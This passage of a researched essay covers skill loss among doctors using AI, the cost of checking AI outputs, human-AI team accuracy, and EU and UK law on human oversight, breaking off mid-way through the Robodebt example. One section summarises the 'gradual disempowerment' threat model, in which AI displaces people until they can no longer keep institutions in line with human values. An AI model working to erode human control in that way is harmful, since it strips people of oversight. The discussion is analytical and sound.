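Loss of skill is easier to measure, at least in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. AI tools now mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

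*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for nearly 28 years on average.

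Their unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed when the centres introduced AI. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Doctors may have hurried because they had more patients to examine. Zhou also suspects that the two groups of patients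 differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

The results with AI switched on add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was a higher rate than they achieved without it, but no higher than their unaided rate a few months earlier. If the patients and the pace of work had stayed the same, the tool should have lifted the rate above its old level. A change in either could explain part of the fall in the unaided rate. The doctors may also have become less watchful whether or not they were using AI.

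Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. Randomised trials usually find that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, but if exposure to AI lowers unaided performance, some of that apparent benefit may come from a weaker comparison group.

The fall may also have mattered less to patients than the headline figure suggests. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Some of that would happen by chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

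In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably watches for polyps, a doctor may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure those other tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at them. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

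A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea over a longer period. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven were not.

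| | Polish study, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

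Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. Six of the 13 doctors had lower detection rates at the end than at the start, five had higher ones and two stayed about the same. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and their rate afterwards was still slightly higher than at the start. But that difference could be due to chance or to well over a year of extra practice.

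The two studies may not contradict each other. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. An earlier experiment by Troya and others found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively on a day without AI, yet still be able to search properly.

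Other differences between the studies could also matter. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline confined to the smallest ones. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

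The remaining evidence is mixed and mostly weak. A three-year study by Okumura and others, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six endoscopists and concluded that those who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. In a review published in October 2026, Sánchez identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill in medicine and called it an early signal. His review did not include the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June.

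Together, these studies suggest that a temporary drop in vigilance is more likely than a lasting loss of skill, at least among doctors who were already experts. They provide little evidence about people who use AI for many years or people who never learn to do the work without it.

### When losing a skill matters

The usual explanation of deskilling is that people lose skills they do not use. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), a paper on precision medicine, summarises this literature. When clinicians delegate a task, they have fewer chances to practise it, be corrected and consolidate what they know, and their work shifts from doing the task to monitoring it. Trainees are at greater risk because they may never acquire the skill.

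De-skilling among managers is still a theory. The management scholar Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues use the term "epistemic de-skilling" for the concern that managers who rely on AI could lose some of their ability to form and defend their own judgements. This is a plausible extension of the medical argument, but it would be difficult to test, because nobody can confirm that a manager chose the right supplier in the way a laboratory can confirm whether a doctor removed an adenoma. Companies also seldom have a record of how well a manager chose before she had AI.

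People also often lose skills without harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

The Royal Majesty's officers did not need to navigate by the stars as long as they checked the GPS against Loran-C or some other source. A skill can therefore be safe to lose if the organisation has another way to discover that the machine is wrong, and if somebody still uses that check.

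In recruitment, this test separates skills that look equally important. A recruiter who can no longer write a job advertisement without AI has lost little, because she and the hiring manager can still read the draft and see whether it describes the job. Losing the ability to judge a technical answer is more serious, because that was her only way to check the AI's model answer. Unless her company has an engineer sit in on the interview, nobody in the process can catch a mistake in that answer.

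An organisation may also need to keep a skill in case it has to take the work back from the AI. The supplier could raise its prices or withdraw the tool, or a court could forbid its use. A company with a few people who can still screen candidates by hand can keep hiring while it looks for a replacement tool. How many it needs depends on how long it could go without hiring.

Most staff may not need deep expertise. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, intermediate users did almost as well as experts, but novices did much worse. The gap was clearest when sessions ran into trouble. Novices abandoned 19% of these without producing anything, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If other work follows the same pattern, an organisation can let many of its staff lose some expertise without much harm, but it will have problems if they become novices.

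An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI slowly, through who gets hired and trained. Experienced recruiters may keep most of what they know for years after the company adopts AI, so it sees no decline. Their successors, though, will have learned the job with the tool. When the experienced staff retire, there may be nobody left to teach the work without it. A later section examines one proposed remedy, regular practice without AI.

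### When organisations need people less

These changes affect individuals, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole institutions, describing a process they call "gradual disempowerment". As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI will increasingly outcompete people for roles in the economy, culture and other systems that society depends on, and as those systems need people less, people will become less able to keep them in line with human values. This can happen without any single decision going wrong or any AI seizing control.

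A company with twenty recruiters has to take their objections to a bad policy seriously, because it cannot hire anyone without them. If the company later needs only two people to supervise an AI hiring tool, their objections carry less weight. They also see fewer candidates, so they notice fewer problems to object to.

Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with fully independent AI systems. If recruiters who accept a tool's standards fill jobs faster than those who apply their own, companies will favour the faster recruiters, and the tool's standards will spread even if few recruiters would have chosen them. Handing over value judgements would then affect a whole labour market, although each recruiter played only a small part.

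The main objection is that people have sources of influence besides being needed for the work. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and retired people vote. Owners, boards, regulators and courts would keep their legal powers if AI did most of the work, and they could use AI to monitor companies more closely than they can now. Companies also have to sell to human customers, who can switch to competitors. On this view, people could hand many tasks to AI and still decide what those tasks are for.

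The objection shows that people can lose work without losing control. They could still lose control in practice, because formal authority does not guarantee influence. A board can vote to replace a hiring tool, but it needs someone to tell it what the tool gets wrong. If only another AI system can tell it, the board's control depends on whether that system is accurate and whether anyone can check.

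Kulveit and colleagues make a forecast that none of the studies described here tests. The Claude Code data are consistent with both the forecast and the objection to it. People gave up most of the decisions about how to do the work and kept most of the decisions about what to do, as one would expect if the objection were right. But the data cover only seven months and one kind of work, in which users generally knew what they wanted before they started.

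## When is it right to follow the machine?

An organisation should follow the machine when the burden of having a person check its decisions outweighs the harm from the mistakes the check prevents. This is more likely when the machine is more accurate than the person. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A reviewer can therefore make a good system worse. Most of the remaining reasons for keeping a reviewer concern things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as whose values a decision reflects and who is accountable for it.

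Earlier sections dealt mostly with people who accepted a machine's wrong answers, but rejecting its right ones also does damage. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 90 of 100 candidates correctly and a recruiter assesses 80 correctly. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so the tool must be right in ten more disagreements than she is. If she always overrules it, the company makes ten fewer correct decisions than if it had followed the tool, and it has paid for a tool that changes nothing. She can improve on the tool's results only if she can tell when it is wrong.

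### How accurate does the AI need to be?

The first study by Shaw and Nave, with the rigged chatbot, allows a rough calculation. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles unaided, and those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a share *r* of the time, the average accuracy of people with access is:

0.710*r* + 0.315(1 − *r*)

Access to the chatbot would raise the average score above the unaided 0.458 if the chatbot were right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, because a right answer added 0.25 to the score and a wrong one took away only 0.14.

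The same formula suggests that people with a good chatbot would defer too little. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would solve 90%. Copying every answer works better once *r* passes about 0.52.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however often the chatbot is right, which is doubtful. If the chatbot were wrong only once in twenty answers, people would have less reason to look for mistakes and might catch fewer. If they solved none of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, and nothing else changed, the break-even accuracy would rise to about 0.65. The figures also come from trick puzzles, so an employer can't use them to decide how accurate a hiring tool needs to be.

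A good average can also hide costly failures, because the puzzles all counted equally, while some mistakes at work cost more than others. Suppose a tool prevents 50 ordinary misjudgements a year at a company, each costing £200, but adds two unlawful rejections costing £20,000 each. The company makes 48 fewer mistakes but is £30,000 worse off.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the severity of mistakes in AI advice on cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the model, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, which a doctor can easily overlook because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one.

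### When is a check worth making?

A check is worth making when:

probability of an error × loss if it goes through × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong decision costs a company £100, and a recruiter who spends £1 of her time opening the file catches half of the tool's mistakes. If the tool is wrong in 6% of cases, each check saves £3 on average (0.06 × £100 × 0.5), so she should open the file. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves only 50p on average, so she should follow the tool without checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

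At 1%, skipping the checks still leaves 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000, and the recruiter would have caught about 50 of them. If the losses just add up, the company is right to accept them, because checking would cost £10,000 and save £5,000. But the mistakes may be connected. If most of the 100 involve women whose career breaks the tool misreads, the company could face a discrimination claim that costs far more than £100 a person. One check that exposed the fault could also prevent many later mistakes. A company therefore has reason to check a sample of cases even when no single case justifies the cost of checking it.

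The rule also leaves out the right answers that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose the same recruiter overturns 1% of the tool's correct decisions.

| Over 10,000 cases | Tool wrong in 6% | Tool wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without a reviewer | 600 | 100 |
| Mistakes the recruiter corrects | 300 | 50 |
| Right answers she changes to wrong ones | 94 | 99 |
| Mistakes after her review | 394 | 149 |

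She improves the first tool and makes the second one worse, although she is equally careful with both.

The result depends heavily on what share of mistakes the reviewer catches. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, described earlier, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Even if the tool was wrong in 6% of cases, a recruiter with that catch rate would save about 82p per check, which is less than the check costs. A later section covers ways to measure the catch rate.

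Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the time lost when a reviewer misjudges an AI's error rate. The model assumes that a mistake takes five minutes on average to find and ten hours to fix if the reviewer misses it. If the AI is wrong in one draft in ten, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves time on checking but loses about 33 minutes per task overall because of missed mistakes. One who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should check more.

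Lijo also gives a rule of thumb for when to stop. A company can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate once the number of consecutive correct drafts reaches three divided by the break-even rate. For the recruiter's 2%, that is about 150 drafts, and each check must be thorough enough to find any mistake.

The time needed to check AI's work varies greatly between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this time can limit the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. When software copies details from a form, a person can check them much faster than she could copy them, so the tool is worth having even if she checks everything. But checking an assessment of someone's leadership takes nearly as long as making one, so a company that insists on a full review of such assessments may save no time by using AI.

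### How well do people and AI work together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tests with different scoring could be compared. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

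When the AI was stronger than the person, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's alone by 0.54, but when the person was stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46. The first two rows of the table come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, and the third comes from a later trial with doctors.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
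| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Reasoning through medical cases | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |

One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another, which is that people treat AI advice as independent evidence even when it rests on information they have already used. A recruiter who likes a CV and then sees that the AI scored it highly may think she has two reasons to invite the candidate, although both come from the same CV.

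Most of the systems in those experiments were older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

The shortfall is less certain than the gain. It rests on only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers knew afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while an organisation has to choose in advance. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that a second full judgement adds little, but the studies differed in other ways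 too.

Some teams of a person and an AI model perform better than either member. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made the final stock orders after seeing a language model's recommendation scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. All three arrangements also used a conventional optimisation algorithm.

Medical trials mostly show that doctors do better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The table's third row comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which tested 70 US clinicians with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs. The AI's higher score could have been due to chance, and the paper's abstract gives it as 90%, not 87%. The 101 doctors whom Wu and colleagues studied also did better with AI (GPT-5.4), but many AI systems scored higher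 alone. The doctors often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did. The doctors evidently knew things the model had missed, but ignoring its recommendations lowered their scores by more than this knowledge raised them.

Following the AI can correct many more mistakes than it causes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing an AI's answers and sources. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. People who are already accurate have less to gain. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

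### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of these studies used puzzles or written cases, but a Swedish trial tested AI in routine breast screening and followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk ones while two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

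The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear result | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

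Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced their reading work by 44%. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer were diagnosed later, after a clear result. That drop could be due to chance, but the trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not worse on this measure by more than the margin set in advance. Some of the 76 extra cancers might have surfaced after the two-year follow-up or never caused harm, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than the difference in detection rates suggests.

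In this trial, the AI determined which mammograms got a second reader, but a radiologist still read every one. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing them.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women went further by letting AI clear low-risk mammograms without any radiologist reading them, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The share of women called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so per 1,000 women screened, the new procedure found one more cancer and called back seven more women.

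### What accuracy leaves out

Whether one more cancer found justifies seven more call-backs depends on how people weigh an early diagnosis against unnecessary worry and tests, which more accurate software cannot settle. Recruiters face similar questions, such as how much a career break should count. Human reviewers bring values to each case, but those values vary between reviewers and may go unnoticed. An organisation can often do better by debating the trade-off openly, writing down what it decides and having the machine apply that, as long as someone can still raise a case the policy did not foresee.

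People affected by a decision also want someone who can explain it and change it. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and that keeping a person involved may make sense even if the AI alone would perform better. But a recruiter who only glanced at a rejected file can offer the candidate little more than someone to complain to. She makes the company accountable only if she can find out why the tool rejected him and has the power to reverse the decision.

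A single tool can also repeat one mistake across every application, whereas twenty recruiters make different mistakes, so a candidate whom one rejects unfairly may get through with another. Adding human reviewers does not necessarily restore that variety. In the hiring experiment described in the opening section, participants followed a biased AI's preference about 90% of the time. A second AI might add some variety. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, although the gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

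A shared tool is also an attractive target for manipulation, because an applicant who discovers wording that raises the score can pass it on to thousands of others. A recruiter who reads the CVs may notice the same odd phrase recurring, but she won't if she reads only the tool's summaries. A charming candidate or a persuasive chatbot can manipulate people too, though a trick that works on one recruiter may fail on the next.

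A machine that did well on past cases may need adjusting when conditions change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers in past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough that they needed to reset the system's cut-off. Someone has to watch for such changes, but reviewing each case may be a poor way to do it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study by Liu and others in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on three tasks with examples unlike its training data.

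Anyone who raises these objections to AI has to answer the question Wu and colleagues ask of medical advice: "compared with what?" In their cases, doing nothing could have led to severe harm 37% of the time, more often than following any of the models they tested. A hospital that delays useful advice until an overworked doctor can approve it may also harm patients. Having a reviewer sign every output is therefore hard to justify unless the reviewer demonstrably catches mistakes. It is easier to justify paying someone to set the trade-offs, hear complaints, look for patterns across many decisions and stop the system when it fails.

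### How the balance moves as models improve

As AI makes fewer mistakes, fewer checks are worth doing. In the model Lijo describes, a reviewer who knows the error rate spends less time checking a more accurate AI, but the share of finished drafts that still contain a mistake stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Better AI therefore makes the work faster before it makes it more accurate. It also outperforms the reviewer at more tasks, and on those tasks her changes are more likely to do harm.

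Improvement is uneven, however. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because they did well at some difficult tasks and failed at some simpler ones. Models have advanced a great deal since, but a company still has to compare the AI with its staff on the particular task, and repeat the comparison when either changes.

The other terms in the checking rule can change too. Organisations tend to give better systems more important decisions, so each remaining mistake may cost more. Suppose the error rate of the recruiter's tool falls from 6% to 1%, but the company starts using it for appointments where a mistake costs £1,000 instead of £100. If she still catches half of the mistakes, each check saves £5 on average, up from £3. If she catches only one in ten, because the remaining mistakes are subtler or she has lost some of her skill at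 spotting them, each check saves £1 and barely covers its cost.

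## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

EU and UK law require an organisation to give a human reviewer the competence and authority to change a machine's output. If the reviewer has both but approves cases without properly considering them, the law can still treat the decisions as automated. None of the rules sets a minimum time per case or a share of mistakes that a reviewer must catch. The main EU rules on oversight do not apply until December 2027.

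### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 covers human oversight. It applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

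- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

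The AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough. Skitka's experiment supports their doubt, because her students followed most of the automated aid's wrong directives despite her warning.

The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric, because only the provider's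 duties mention the bias. Yet the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles and whether she has other work, and both affect how well she checks.

Regulators will also find compliance hard to test. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it is harder to confirm that its overseers remain aware of their own bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives this awareness as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle.

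### Later dates and a softer duty to train

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The AI Act dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
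|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Applies to all AI systems; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (automated decisions) | Applies now |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (automated decisions) | Apply since 5 February 2026; the regulator's guidance is still a draft |

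The same amendments weakened Article 4, as the old and new wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

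The duty still covers every organisation that uses AI at work, including one that only gives its staff a chatbot. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that organisations do not need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. It recommends keeping records of any training, because an organisation whose untrained staff cause harm could be in breach of its duty of care. For reviewers of high-risk systems, the stricter wording of Article 26 will apply from December 2027, so a bank that leaves its credit officers untrained will not be able to rely on the softer wording of Article 4.

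### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on wider changes to the GDPR, but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

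In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber's systems had suspended accounts over suspected fraud and suspended or closed them over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), Uber disagrees, says its policies include human reviews, and plans to appeal.

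A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person is involved. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud was much more than symbolic.

The UK has kept a version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, but it has replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, contest the result and ask a human to review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

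These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant information into account. She has to assess the decision before the organisation applies it. Helping to design the system does not count as meaningful involvement, and neither does spot-checking, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

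The organisation therefore has a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role, because the person affected loses the specific right to a human review afterwards if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. If the organisation claims meaningful involvement when the review is a formality, that person gets neither a real decision-maker nor the safeguards.

The ICO has acted on this in recruitment by writing to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about jobseekers (ICO, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026). It asked for better practice, and all 16 committed to act on its recommendations. The announcement mentions no fines. EU regulators plan to look at the same subject together in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

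The ICO's criteria are not final either. They come from a draft it published for consultation in March 2026, which will inform a statutory code of practice. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### A credit officer with 200 applications a day

Suppose a bank's software scores each loan application and recommends approval or refusal, and a credit officer confirms or changes the result. If she handles 200 applications a day in seven hours without a break, she has 2 minutes and 6 seconds for each.

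| What the ICO expects of her | How she does |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision while it can still change | She acts before the applicant hears, but has time for little more than the score and a summary |
| Be able to influence the outcome | She passes, because the software lets her change any result |
| Have discretion and authority | She passes only if she can depart from the score without missing her daily target or needing a manager's permission |
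| Understand the system and its limits | It depends on whether the bank has told her what the score leaves out and which applicants it misjudges |
| Take the relevant information into account | She fails on every application where she has not looked at the applicant's income and debts |

Whether a decision counts as human or automated can differ from one application to the next. If a credit reviewer studies 20 borderline applications and confirms the other 180 on the score alone, the 20 are human decisions and the 180 are probably automated. The ICO lists automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect, so the applicants she refuses on the score alone should get the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

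Two minutes can be enough. A reviewer with a well-designed screen may need only a minute to see that an applicant's existing repayments exceed his salary. The workload is a reason to doubt that she considers each case, but the bank could address this with records of what she looked at and why she agreed or disagreed. The ICO expects an organisation to record how the human was involved, and a log of clicks does not show this.

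The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to an outside agency if the bank's loan officer nearly always follows its score, even though the officer takes the final decision.

The AI Act may not give the officer more time. The software company could meet every requirement of Article 14 and she would still have two minutes. The best argument against her workload will be that Article 26 entitles her to "necessary support", which could include time. Nobody has tested that reading because the article does not yet apply.

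The bank could instead admit that the routine decisions are automated. UK law generally allows such automation with the safeguards, while in the EU the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If the software decided 150 clear cases and the officer took the other 50, she would have over eight minutes for each. She would see none of the wrong refusals among the 150 unless an applicant complained or the bank gave her a sample to check.

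### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that people cannot do the oversight that rules like these expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and their changes often make decisions worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. In his view, such policies also do harm, because they make a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the software company blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

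Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that case. By this standard, the bank could not cite its credit officer as a safeguard until it had shown that she catches wrong scores while reviewing 200 applications a day.

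Experiments on public decisions partly support his claim about people, though they suggest that reviewers do more than follow the machine. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias. They compared how far people followed a prediction from an algorithm with how far they followed the same prediction from a human expert, and found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more. This test is narrower than most of those described earlier, because it would also show no difference if people deferred too much to both advisers.

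In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group a person belonged to, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch authorities were found to have wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from one experiment with members of the public, and the result for officials may not last once the scandal fades.

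If the credit officer does adhere selectively, the bank won't see it in an ordinary override rate. She might change 5% of the software's recommendations, which looks like independent judgement, but mostly to approve rejected applicants who resemble her. The bank would have to compare her overrides across groups of applicants to detect this.

### Robodebt

Careful reviewers could not have fixed the failure of Australia's "Robodebt" scheme one case at a time. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated process to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often showed only a total for a longer period. When people did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights.

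Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income while claiming, but the system treats A$500 a fortnight as undeclared income and calculates a debt.

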